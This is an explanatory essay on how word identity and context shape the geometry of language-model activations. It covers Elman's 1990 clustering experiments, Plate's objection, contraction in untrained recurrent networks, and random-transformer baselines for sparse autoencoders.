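# Lexical Input Features and the Geometry of Transformer Activations

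## What does it mean for a word to shape the geometry of activations?

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Most current ones are transformers, a type of neural network that turns each piece of the text into a long list of numbers and then revises that list in a series of steps called layers. The list for one piece of text at one layer is an activation. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so activations have a geometry. There are distances and angles between them, and they often form groups. Researchers usually find something recognisable in these groups, such as nouns, months or computer code. It is harder than it looks to tell whether such a group reflects something the network computed or mostly the words in the input.

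### One sentence on its way through

The model first splits a sentence into tokens. In "October was cold", an example from Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, each word is one token. The model splits rarer words into several pieces because, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, the number of distinct words keeps growing with the amount of text, so no fixed list of whole words would suffice. A token is one occurrence, while a word type is a word counted once, however often it occurs. One of Jurafsky and Martin's example sentences has 16 running words but 14 types, because "the" occurs three times.

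The model then looks up the word in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of d numbers for each type in the vocabulary (d was 512 in the first transformer and is 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA). For "October", it copies the "October" row. GPT-2 then adds a second vector for the position in the text. LLaMA models add position information later, inside the attention step, so their starting vector is just the embedding, as *Curved Inference* (2025) notes. In such a model, every "October" in every text starts at the same point, so the geometry at the input to the first layer is lexical by construction.

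Each layer then makes two additions:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. To update "cold", an attention head computes a query vector from "cold", and a key vector and a value vector from each of the three words. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score. The head scales the scores and converts them into weights that sum to one. It then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at "cold". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small two-layer network) works on each position separately, so information from other tokens enters only through attention, as Jurafsky and Martin point out.

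In a model that works from left to right, no position receives information from later ones. The activation at "October", the first word, therefore depends only on that word at every layer. Activations at later words can also depend on the words before them. If the sentence had been "October was wet", the activations at "was" would have been the same at every layer.

Adding up all the steps shows that the activation at any layer equals the original embedding plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream this way in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. The embedding is still a term in that sum at the last layer, but the word may no longer be visible there. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components erase earlier contributions by adding their negatives. The later terms depend on both the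 word and its context. The first MLP works on a vector that came largely from the word, and the query with which "cold" selects its context also comes from "cold". Word and context therefore cannot be read off as separate terms in the sum.

After the last layer L the model normalises the vector (LN below), multiplies it by an unembedding matrix W, which has one row per vocabulary item, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

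p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h_L))

A transformer with no layers could only predict the next word from the current one, so it would learn pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Layers let it use the rest of the text. As a rule of thumb, Jurafsky and Martin say that the residual stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually the next token in the late layers, because the model is trained to predict the next token.

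### Four ways for two activations to be close

A lexical feature is a property of the input word itself, regardless of the sentence it appears in: its identity, spelling, length, frequency or usual part of speech. "October", for example, is a capitalized noun with seven letters. Such properties can shape geometry in crude ways. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) made each token's embedding from a picture of its characters and kept it frozen during training. The pictures were all the same size, so longer tokens produced denser ones, and the embeddings clustered by length. The trained embeddings of another model, Mistral Nemo, instead grouped loosely by meaning, with numbers, professions and animals each lying somewhat closer together.

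The simplest reason for two activations to be close is that the same word appears at both positions. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) measures how common this is by calculating the share of each token's nearest neighbours that have the same word type. The share was close to 1 in early and middle layers. By the final layers, it had dropped to around 0.2–0.4 in the most varied samples, still about a thousand times the share expected from randomly drawn neighbours.

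Different words may also belong to the same class, as "October" and "March" do, or "on" and "under". In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) could recover a token's grammatical role from geometric measurements alone. They also found that closed-class words (articles, prepositions and other small fixed sets) spread into more dimensions at an earlier layer than nouns and verbs do, and collapse again sooner. Grammatical role is only partly lexical, though, because a word like "cold" can be an adjective or a noun, depending on context.

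Activations can also be close because their contexts are similar, and this effect is clearest when the word is held fixed. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) does this with reasoning that models had written out. The study picked tokens that were frequent in two different kinds of reasoning step and followed each occurrence through the layers. The occurrences were mixed together in the early layers, separated by kind of step in the middle-to-late layers, and mixed again somewhat in the final layer. Since the word is the same throughout, it cannot have caused the separation. However, the study measured the separation along directions chosen to represent the steps, so the result does not show that context dominates the space as a whole.

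The prediction of the next word also shapes the geometry. "She opened" and "he sat on" end in words of different classes, but "the" is a likely continuation of both. In the formula above, the prediction depends only on the final vector. So if two positions yield almost the same prediction, their final vectors must, after normalisation, nearly agree in every direction to which the unembedding matrix is sensitive.

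These sources of closeness are hard to separate in ordinary text. Two occurrences of "United" share a word, a class, and quite possibly a topic, and both have a good chance of being followed by "States". Similarly, Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a response to the token "Socrates" in a syllogism might be a response to the word's identity, its being a name, its role as the subject of a premise, or merely its capital letter.

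Averaging can partly separate a word's contribution to an activation from that of its context. Adler and colleagues take all the occurrences of a type at one layer and compute their mean, the type's centroid. Each activation is its type's centroid plus a deviation, which must come from something other than the word's identity. The centroid is not purely lexical either, because it averages over the contexts in which the word normally appears. Adler and colleagues also ran each type through the network without any surrounding text. The result predicted the centroids less well than a model that included average attention to other words, and the gap widened with depth. A word can therefore predict much of an activation even if the network did not compute that part from the word alone.

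### Measuring closeness

Researchers mostly use two measures to compare activations, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The two measures can rank the same vectors differently. Let a = (1, 2), b = (2, 4) and c = (2, 1). The Euclidean distance from a to c is √2, about 1.41, which is shorter than the distance from a to b, √5, about 2.24. But the cosine similarity of a and b is higher, at 1 compared with 0.8 for a and c, because a and b point in the same direction.

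This matters in practice because some activations are far longer than others. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* shows that in the middle layers of both GPT-2 and LLaMA, the vector at the first position of a text is extremely long. In LLaMA, this holds for nearly any word in that position. A few such vectors can dominate an analysis that uses Euclidean distance, whereas cosine similarity does not depend on length.

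Cosine can hide the differences between activations that share a large component. Two activations picked at random from the same layer often have a cosine above 0.5, according to *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026), which models each activation as a large vector common to the whole layer plus some noise. Suppose four activations are (11, 10), (10, 11), (9, 10) and (10, 9). The cosine of (11, 10) and (9, 10) is 0.995. Subtracting the mean of all four, (10, 10), turns these two into (1, 0) and (−1, 0), whose cosine is −1. Adler and colleagues therefore subtract the mean from their activations before computing any of their scores.

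Centring moves every point by the same amount, so it doesn't change Euclidean distances. It also doesn't correct for the few "rogue" dimensions in which activations vary far more than in the rest. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) corrects for these by dividing each dimension by its standard deviation. Centring and rescaling are both reasonable choices, and each changes which points count as neighbours under at least one common measure.

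### Finding groups

K-means divides points into k groups, where the researcher picks k. It starts from k provisional centroids, assigns each point to the nearest one, replaces each centroid with the mean of the points it received, and repeats until no point moves. Take six points in the plane:

A (1, 2), B (2, 1), C (3, 3), D (7, 8), E (8, 7), F (9, 9)

Let k be 2 and start, rather badly, with the centroids on A and C.

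| Round | Centroids | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 2) and (3, 3) | A, B | C, D, E, F |
| 2 | (1.5, 1.5) and (6.75, 6.75) | A, B, C | D, E, F |
| 3 | (2, 2) and (8, 8) | A, B, C | D, E, F |

In round 2, C is 2.1 from the first centroid and 5.3 from the second, so it moves to the first cluster. In round 3, no point changes cluster and the procedure stops.

The answer looks right because the points do form two clumps. If we instead set k to 3 and start from A, C and D, the procedure stops with A and B together, C on its own, and D, E and F together. C is now separate because the procedure had to form a third group, even though the points are the same. K-means returns k groups whatever the data, even when the data are evenly spread, and different starting points can give different groups. Finding 50 clusters in a set of activations therefore shows only that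 k was set to 50. It may be informative to check what the clusters contain and whether they recur with other starting points and other samples.

Hierarchical clustering needs no k. It starts with every point as its own group and repeatedly joins the two nearest groups until one is left. With the six points, it joins A to B and D to E, then adds C to the first pair and F to the second, and finally joins the two triples. The joins form a tree. The researcher still has to choose how to measure the distance between groups (by their nearest members, say, or their average) and where to cut the tree. Jeffrey Elman used this method in 1990 on a small network he had trained on very short sentences.

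Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. For the six points, the first component is the diagonal, which accounts for 98% of the variance. When the data have thousands of dimensions, researchers often plot only the first two components. PCA treats large variation as meaningful, which it may not be. For example, a dominant component in the frozen picture embeddings was token length.

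A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property, such as part of speech, from labelled activations. If it succeeds, the property can be decoded from the activations, but the network doesn't necessarily use that information.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the notation of Zhang and Wang, the rebuilt activation is b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ, where b is a constant vector, the d's are the learned directions, and the f's measure how strongly each direction is present. There are many more directions than dimensions (the SAEs in their study have 4,000 to 128,000 directions), but for any one token nearly all the f's should be zero. Unlike k-means, which puts each activation in a single group, an SAE can describe an activation as partly "month", partly "start of sentence"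 and partly a feature that nobody has named.

### What interpretability researchers mean by a feature

The directions that an SAE learns are usually called features, but the word is ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to single neurons, directions in activation space and components of circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points to a worse confusion, between a part of the model and a property of the input. A lexical feature is only a property of the input, as "October" has seven letters whether or not any network encodes that fact.

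A feature of the model is usually defined as a direction tied to a property that people can interpret and that the model uses. Barez and colleagues allow other geometric structures besides directions, but they too require the structure to predict the concept and to be causally relevant to it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts much the same two conditions for SAEs.

Showing that a direction is tied to a property requires different evidence from showing that the model uses the direction. For the first, a researcher compares activations with inputs, checking, for example, whether values along the direction are high on the names of months and low elsewhere. Clusters, principal components and probes all supply this sort of evidence. For the second, a researcher has to change the activation while the model is running and see whether the output changes accordingly. One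 way to do this is activation patching, which swaps in an activation from another run.

The frozen picture embeddings show that a feature can be visible in the geometry without the model having learned it. The embeddings clearly cluster by token length, but this comes from resizing the pictures, before the model had learned anything. The clusters don't show whether the trained layers above use length.

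## What did clustering show on very simple sentences?

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a small network on artificial sentences such as "woman smash plate". He gave it no information about which words were nouns and which were verbs, so its input vectors, unlike the frozen picture embeddings, contained nothing about the property being studied. The network's activations still fell into groups of nouns and verbs. Hill (2024), in *Why transformers are obviously good models of language*, knows of no earlier analysis of what words in context mean inside a neural network.

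### Ten thousand small sentences

The vocabulary had 29 words, 18 nouns and 11 verbs. Elman sorted them into classes, such as human nouns, food nouns and verbs of destruction, and wrote templates for combining the classes. One template is a human noun, then a verb of eating, then a food noun, which yields "woman eat sandwich". A program generated 10,000 sentences by choosing templates at random and filling each slot with a random word of the right class. The sentences had two or three words each, about 27,400 words in all. (The text and tables of the paper disagree slightly about this total, and also about whether there were 12 or 13 classes and 15 or 16 templates.)

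The templates give each class of noun its own set of positions:

| Class | Examples | As first word | As third word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | man, woman | before every class of verb | after verbs like "chase" with a human subject; after "eat" with an aggressive subject |
| Animal | cat, mouse | before "eat" and verbs like "chase" or "move" | after verbs like "chase" with an animal subject; after "eat" with an aggressive subject |
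| Aggressive | dragon, monster | before "eat" and verbs like "smash" | never |
| Inanimate | book, rock | before verbs like "move", with no object | after verbs like "smell" or "move" |
| Fragile | glass, plate | never | after verbs like "smash" |
| Food | cookie, sandwich | never | after "eat" |

Animacy is normally a matter of meaning, but in these sentences word order also indicates it, because only animate nouns come before "eat".

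The network received each word as a one-hot vector of 31 numbers, with a 1 in a position unique to that word and 0 everywhere else (two positions were spare). The vectors for any two words have a cosine of 0 and a Euclidean distance of √2, so "man" is exactly as far from "woman" as it is from "smash". Hierarchical clustering of the input vectors would therefore have no nearest pair to merge first.

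The program then joined all the sentences into one stream with no full stops. One stretch reads "woman smash plate cat move man break car boy move girl eat bread". The network read the stream one word at a time and had to predict the next word at each step.

### The network and its score

Elman used a simple recurrent network, which he had adapted from an earlier design by Michael Jordan. Instead of attention, such a network has only a copy of its own previous activation to connect it to earlier words. Leaving out constant terms, it computes two things at each word:

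h(t) = f(U · x(t) + V · h(t−1))

y(t) = f(W · h(t))

Here x(t) is the one-hot vector of the current word, h(t) is the activation, a vector of 150 numbers, and y(t) is the output, with one number for each position in the word vectors. The function f maps every number into the range from 0 to 1. U, V and W are matrices with about 32,000 weights in total. Multiplying U by a one-hot vector picks out one column of U, so each word has its own column of 150 weights, just as each word in a transformer has its own row in the embedding matrix. The activation at "smash" in "woman smash plate" depends on "smash" through U and on the earlier words through V.

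After each word, backpropagation adjusted the weights to reduce the difference between the network's output and the vector of the word that came next. Elman ran the whole stream through the network six times and then froze the weights.

The network's error against the actual next words was 0.88, close to the 1.0 that a network would score by always outputting zeros. No network could score well on this measure, because several verbs can follow "woman", for example, and the choice among them is random. Elman therefore compared the outputs with the probabilities of each next word. For each position in the training stream, he counted how often each word came next in all the sentences that began the same way. The root-mean-square error against these probabilities was 0.053.

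He also computed the cosine between the output and the probabilities, which averaged 0.916. Unlike the error, the cosine does not penalise an output that has the right proportions but does not add up to 1.

Both scores were measured on the training sentences. With 29 words and these templates there are probably fewer than a thousand different sentences, so the 10,000 must contain many repeats, and a network could do well by memorising them. Elman saw this possibility, so he looked at the activations. If the network had learned general facts about classes of words, he expected to find the classes there.

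### The tree

He ran the stream through the frozen network again and saved the activation at every word. He then averaged all the activations for each word, which gave 29 centroids, and clustered these hierarchically.

The highest split in the tree separated the verbs from the nouns. The verbs then divided by whether they always, sometimes or never take an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate ones into humans and animals. Elman's diagram also shows finer groups. "Dragon", "lion" and "monster" are together, as are "cat", "dog" and "mouse". Among the inanimate nouns, "bread", "cookie" and "sandwich" form one group, "glass" and "plate" another, and "book", "car" and "rock" a third. The clustering had recovered the noun classes in the table above, which the program used to build the sentences.

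Averaging removes the differences between occurrences of the same word, so Elman also clustered the roughly 27,400 individual activations. The full tree was too large to print, but according to his numerical results, its upper part matched the tree of averages, and every occurrence of a word was on that word's own branch. Within each branch, the occurrences were arranged by context. Most occurrences of "boy" at the start of a sentence formed one group, and most of those at the end formed another, which was grouped further by the preceding words. The branch for "girl" had much the same layout.

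So even in this network, a word's identity had the strongest influence on which activations were close together. Context only moved an occurrence around within its word's region. The tree of averages also shows that these regions were arranged by class.

### Where the classes came from

The classes in the tree must have come from the order of the words. The input vectors are all equally far apart, and the prediction targets are the same one-hot vectors one word later, so the classes could not have come from either. The network had no labels, no sentence boundaries and no information about what any word refers to, and its weights started out random. The only thing "man" shares with "woman" but not with "smash" is the kind of position it occupies in the stream.

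Elman chose the one-hot code to make learning harder, because it removes any resemblance between the forms of words. In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), Elman replaced it with random patterns that could overlap and got similar clusters. Random patterns carry no information about class either, so the argument doesn't depend on the one-hot code.

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that word order is enough to produce such a tree without any network. For each word, they calculated the probabilities of the words that follow it, then clustered the words by these probabilities. The tree was very similar to the one they got from the activations of a network trained on the same kind of sentences.

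However, neither of their trees was as tidy as the original. Nouns and verbs were poorly separated, and some of the smaller classes were mixed up. Their network had also learned the probabilities less well, with an error of 0.2. Chater and Conkey suggested that this might be because they used one input unit per word, but Elman's published description also has one per word. It's not clear what made the difference, but a network of this design does not produce the clean tree every time.

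The argument also doesn't establish how word order affects the activations. Elman attributes this to learning. The output depends only on h(t), so if two words tend to precede the same words, similar activations can produce suitable predictions for both. But h(t) also depends on the previous activation, so the words before "man" directly affect the average activation for "man". The researcher Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging over contexts could therefore group words of the same class even without learning.

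Being a noun is a lexical feature of "man", but the vector for "man" doesn't contain it. The feature depends on how the word is used across the whole stream, whereas token length can be determined from the token alone. If Elman's tree reflects a feature of the input, then "input" must mean all 10,000 sentences.

Elman chose the names of the classes. Nothing in the input stream connects "dragon" with being large or alive. He says that the network has no access to the content of its categories, and he quotes the psychologist Jay McClelland, who compared the task to learning a language by listening to the radio. The words on the "animate" branch are grouped by the positions they can fill, and those positions correspond to animacy because Elman wrote templates in which only animate things eat.

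### A word the network had never seen

Elman warns that it is incorrect to call these activations word representations in the conventional sense, because they also reflect the preceding words. He demonstrated this with an invented word, "zog". He gave it a vector that the network had never received and generated 10,000 new sentences in which "zog" replaced "man" throughout. He ran them through the frozen network and clustered the activations as before. "Zog" appeared exactly where "man" had been, among the human nouns.

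The equations suggest why "zog" resembled "man". Marcus (1998) points out in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* that backpropagation never changes the weights from an input unit whose value is always 0, because every change is proportional to that value. "Zog" probably used one of the two spare places in the vector. If so, its column of U still held the random numbers from before training, which had nothing to do with people, and the resemblance must have come through V, from the activations that preceded "zog". Like "man", "zog" came after the ends of sentences and after pairs such as "woman chase" and "dragon eat".

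The test is therefore good evidence for Elman's warning, since it shows that a word can get its place in the tree from its contexts alone. If "zog" had replaced "plate" instead, it would presumably have landed next to "glass", even with the same vector and frozen weights. But this also makes it harder to read the original tree as a record of what the network had learned about each word, because "zog", about which it had learned nothing, sits among the human nouns just as "man" does.

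Elman suggested that people might use word order in the same way to guess the meaning of a new word. The test gives this only limited support, because the network retained nothing about "zog" in its weights, and Elman compared the word's position in the tree rather than the predictions that followed it.

Predicting a new word is harder for a network than processing one as input. Marcus trained a simple recurrent network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", and then gave it "a blicket is a". People complete this with "blicket", but the network never did. In some runs it produced "rose" or "tulip", and in others it gave no word a high value. Backpropagation adjusts the weights into each output unit separately, so training on "rose" and "tulip" did not help the network predict "blicket". This doesn't contradict the zog result, which required no output for the new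 word, but it shows that a sensible position in the tree doesn't guarantee that the network will use the word correctly.

Elman replied that one cannot expect a network to handle an input it has never used, any more than one can expect people to see infrared. He was more interested in familiar words in new positions. He trained a network on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" occurred as a subject but never as an object, and looked at its predictions after "the girl talks to". Early in training, the network gave "boy" a much lower value than other human nouns. After 10,000 training trials, it did predict "boy" as a possible object. By then the activation for "boy" was close to those for "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", words that appeared in many of the same contexts as "boy". After much longer training, still without "boy" as an object, the prediction weakened again.

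In this case, a word's position among the clusters correlates with what the network predicts. Elman attributes the prediction to the similarity of the activations. This is plausible because the output is computed from the activation, but he did not test it by altering the activation for "boy" and checking whether the prediction changed.

### Sentences with more than one clause

*Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) moved on to sentences such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats", where the verb "feed" has to agree with a noun four words back. The vocabulary had 23 items, and each activation had 70 numbers. The network failed to learn when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in stages to 75%. On new sentences, the mean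 cosine between its outputs and the true probabilities was 0.852.

For this network, Elman switched from clustering to principal components, because a cluster tree shows which activations are similar but not how the activation changes from one word to the next. He followed the activation along single components as the network read a sentence. The second component differed between "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" from the first word until the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer matters and the difference disappeared. Components 1 and 3 together separated verbs by whether they take an object, and subjects from objects. Components 1 and 11 showed how deeply a clause was embedded in other clauses, though less clearly after about three levels.

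The eleventh component accounts for much less variance than the first, so a plot of the top two would not have shown it. Elman had 70 components to choose from, and he presents those in which he found a pattern.

Some of these patterns cannot be lexical. "Boy" is always a noun, but the network's activations for it differed depending on whether it was the subject or the object of the sentence. Elman concluded that words are more like cues that move the network from one state to another than like building blocks. He compared them to the numbers in a lock's combination, where the effect of each number depends on the ones before it.

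### Why this was an easy case

Elman could tell in 1990 that the tree was right because he had written the classes himself. With only 29 words, the tree fitted on a page and a reader could check every label. The sentences were so short that each possible beginning came up many times, so he could count the words that followed it and calculate the 0.053 and the 0.916. This method would not work on ordinary text, where most long beginnings occur only once.

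"Book", "plate", "smell" and "move" can each be a noun or a verb in English, but in these sentences each was always one or the other. Every template also put the verb second, so the tree can't show whether the network was sensitive to word class or to position. *Unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* (2026), which is modeled on Elman's experiment, instead clusters activations from a large collection of mixed documents, for which nobody has a list of the correct classes.

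## Would the clusters appear without any learning?

"Zog" clustered with the human nouns although Elman's network had learned nothing about it. "Man" might have clustered there without learning too. Tony Plate raised this objection to averaging, and Elman printed it in a footnote. Words of the same class tend to follow the same words, so their averages could be similar without any learning.

### Two nouns and two verbs

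Take a stream in which nouns and verbs alternate. Each noun is "cat" or "dog" and each verb is "eat" or "sleep", at random. Instead of a network, use a simple memory whose state is the current word's one-hot vector joined to a copy of the previous word's. With the words in the order cat, dog, eat, sleep, the state at "cat" after "eat" is

(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0)

"Cat" follows each verb half the time, so averaging over its contexts gives the first row below. The other rows work the same way.

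| Word | Current-word half | Previous-word half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, ½, ½ |
| dog | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, ½, ½ |
| eat | 0, 0, 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0, 0 |
| sleep | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ½, ½, 0, 0 |

"Cat" and "dog" differ by 1 in two places, so their squared distance is 2. "Cat" and "eat" differ by 1 in two places and by ½ in four more, so their squared distance is 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3. Hierarchical clustering therefore joins noun to noun and verb to verb before it joins the two pairs. The resulting tree separates the two word classes even though the memory has no weights and cannot learn.

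Plate's remedy was to cluster the individual tokens and check that each one is closer to other tokens of its own word than to tokens of any other word. The simple memory fails this check because "cat" after "eat" is at squared distance 2 from both "cat" after "sleep" and "dog" after "eat". Elman's network passed because every occurrence of a word was on that word's own branch.

However, the memory also passes Plate's check after a small change. If it stores the previous word at half strength, with a ½ in place of the 1, two tokens of "cat" are at most 0.5 apart (in squared distance), while a "cat" and a "dog" are at least 2 apart. On average a "cat" and a "dog" are 2.25 apart, and a noun and a verb are always 2.5 apart. A tree of the individual tokens will therefore put each word on its own branch, then join the nouns together and the verbs together, as Elman's full tree did. The check can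 show that a word's identity matters more than its context, but not that learning put the words into classes.

Elman's tree separates verbs that never take an object from other verbs, which is harder to get without learning. In his templates, "sleep" never takes an object and "smell" always does, but both come only after human nouns, so a memory of the preceding words would give no basis for separating them. The difference lies in the words that follow, which the network was learning to predict. The split between nouns and verbs is more striking, but it is weaker evidence of learning.

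### Random recurrent networks

A real network mixes its inputs in a more complicated way than the simple memory does, but untrained networks also form clusters. In 1988, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues published a cluster tree of a simple recurrent network's activations before training, which grouped them by the most recent symbol. Kolen set out to explain why in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (1994).

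Kolen used the Reber grammar, a small diagram of states connected by lettered arrows, in which each path spells out a string. He ran an untrained network of two units with random weights on all the grammar's strings of up to eight letters. Strings with the same last two letters produced similar activations. In this grammar the last two letters determine the state, so the activations also clustered by grammatical state, and a researcher who had trained the network first might have credited the training. But the endings TS, SS and XS are next to one another in the cluster tree, although XS leads to a different state from the other two, which suggests that their activations are grouped by their shared last letter rather than by state.

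Kolen wrote that the clustering "comes for free". He concluded that the most cited discovery credited to training recurrent networks does not depend on training. In his account, training mostly adjusts how the network maps existing clusters to outputs.

The explanation is that each step of such a network usually shrinks distances. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the argument in full. Let f_s be the map from one activation to the next when the network reads the symbol s. It is a contraction if there is a number C below 1 such that, for any two activations x and y,

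|f_s(x) − f_s(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|

Suppose that two different histories have brought the network to x and y, and that it then reads the same r symbols in both cases. Each symbol applies the same map to both activations, so the gap shrinks by a factor of at least C every time. If D is the largest possible distance between two activations, then

gap after r shared symbols ≤ Cʳ · D

So histories with the same recent symbols end up close together, and the more symbols they share, the closer they are.

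Small random weights are enough to make the maps contract. In Elman's equation, h(t) = f(U · x(t) + V · h(t−1)), the term from the current word is the same for both histories, so it cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other. V stretches the remaining difference by at most its norm, ‖V‖, and the slope of the usual S-shaped function f is at most ¼, so C is at most ‖V‖/4. Tiňo and his coauthors used 16 units and initial weights between −0.5 and 0.5. The norm of such a matrix is typically about 2.3, so C is at most about 0.6, and D is √16 = 4. After five shared symbols, the gap is below about 0.3, and after ten it is below about 0.03.

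The bound explains only why similar histories come together. Histories with different last symbols stay apart because each symbol adds its own column of U. If those columns are too similar, the groups overlap. Kolen says the clusters appear once the maps "no longer overlap".

### Predicting with an untrained network

These clusters are also useful for prediction. Tiňo and colleagues ran a sequence through an untrained network, divided its activations into up to 300 groups with k-means, and counted which symbols followed each group. They then predicted each new symbol using the counts for the current activation's group. The network's weights stayed random, so the only learning was in the grouping and counting.

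They tried this on two sequences of four symbols. One recorded changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser. The other consisted of nested strings such as 1243, in which a 3 must later close each 1 and a 4 must close each 2, in reverse order. The scores below measure the average surprise at the next symbol. Perfect prediction would score 0, and giving the four symbols equal probability would score 1. The Markov model predicts from the last few symbols and uses earlier ones where that helps.

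| Model | Laser | Nested strings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Untrained network with counts | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |

The untrained network achieved more than 95% of the trained network's improvement over guessing on the laser data, and two thirds of it on the nested strings. The smaller share makes sense because the symbol that matters in a nested string can be so far back that contraction has almost erased it. No model could have scored much below 0.48 on those strings, so training closed most of the remaining gap.

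Elman's sentences are more like the laser data, because they are so short that the last two words contain nearly everything that helps to predict the next one. An untrained network with counts might also have predicted them well, but Elman reported neither such a test nor a tree from before training. In the later chapter *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén recommend models built on untrained networks as the standard baseline for trained ones. Engineers also use the effect on purpose in echo state machines, which leave the recurrent part random and train only the output layer.

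Clusters in trained recurrent networks can still be informative. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) trained 1,350 networks to recognise artificial languages whose correct states were known. In most of the cases they examined, the clusters matched those states. How strongly a match suggests learning depends on the language. For example, the last few letters of a string don't reveal whether it contains an even number of a's, so a network that grouped strings only by recent letters would mix up the two states. Muškardin and colleagues also built some networks by hand to follow the rules exactly. Even these have a separate cluster for each combination of state and latest symbol, so a network's geometry can reflect the input symbol even when the network computes the right answer.

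### Random transformers

The contraction argument doesn't apply directly to transformers, because a transformer adds to a token's vector at each layer instead of replacing it at each word. But a random transformer has a simpler source of lexical clusters. Two occurrences of "October" start with the same embedding, and the random layers add to it without erasing it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much this matters for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

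| Version | Embeddings | Weights in the layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Step 0 | as at the start of training | as at the start of training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | random | random |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | trained | random |
| Control | a new random vector for every token | trained |

The two re-randomised versions use new weights, drawn for each matrix from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance. In the control, two occurrences of "October" have unrelated input vectors, so the word is no longer recognisable.

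They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, such as "names of months", from passages in which it was active. The model then used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in other passages. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions did worse in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed with size. Their layers were random, but each word had a consistent vector, which kept the score high. The control kept the trained layers but lost the link between a word and its vector, and in the largest model it scored close to chance. This is a harsh control because trained layers can't work normally on noise, but features can still score well on this measure just by tracking words.

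However, the features were not all of the same kind. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over the vocabulary. A feature that is active only on "October" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way, so the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The interpretability score missed this difference because "the word October" is as easy to explain and check as "names of months". Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction. In the control, for example, entropy was high throughout because the features had no consistent connection with words.

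It is still unclear why SAEs work so well on random networks. One possibility is that the input is already a sparse sum of directions. Multiplying such a sum by a random matrix gives another sparse sum, with new directions and the same coefficients. Random layers may also make their input sparser. Heap and colleagues found some support for both ideas in small simulations.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) finds a much clearer difference between trained and random models. It looks for features directly in the dimensions of the activations, without an SAE. Of 175 candidate features, none reached the threshold of 0.75 in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in a random Mistral 7B. A separate search found only one feature across the three random models, which was active on "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". The two results are compatible because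 a random network can easily give "October" its own direction, but nothing in it would group "October" with "March" if their embeddings are random too. A measure that accepts single-word features will therefore score a random network higher than a measure that requires a coherent group of words.

### Clusters from attention

Attention can also create clusters, because mixing in vectors from other tokens can pull tokens towards each other. Mathematicians have proved that in a simplified transformer with only attention and every matrix set to the identity, the tokens of a text gather into clusters and, given unlimited layers, into a single point.

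A 2026 study found something similar in a full model. It compared GPT-2 Large with trained weights and with random weights of the same overall size, using texts of up to about 500 tokens. The clustering method left isolated tokens ungrouped, and about half the tokens were in clusters in both versions. The random model had fewer, larger and tighter clusters, and by its fifth layer most pairs of tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.9. The trained model had about 50 small clusters, spread much more evenly through the space.

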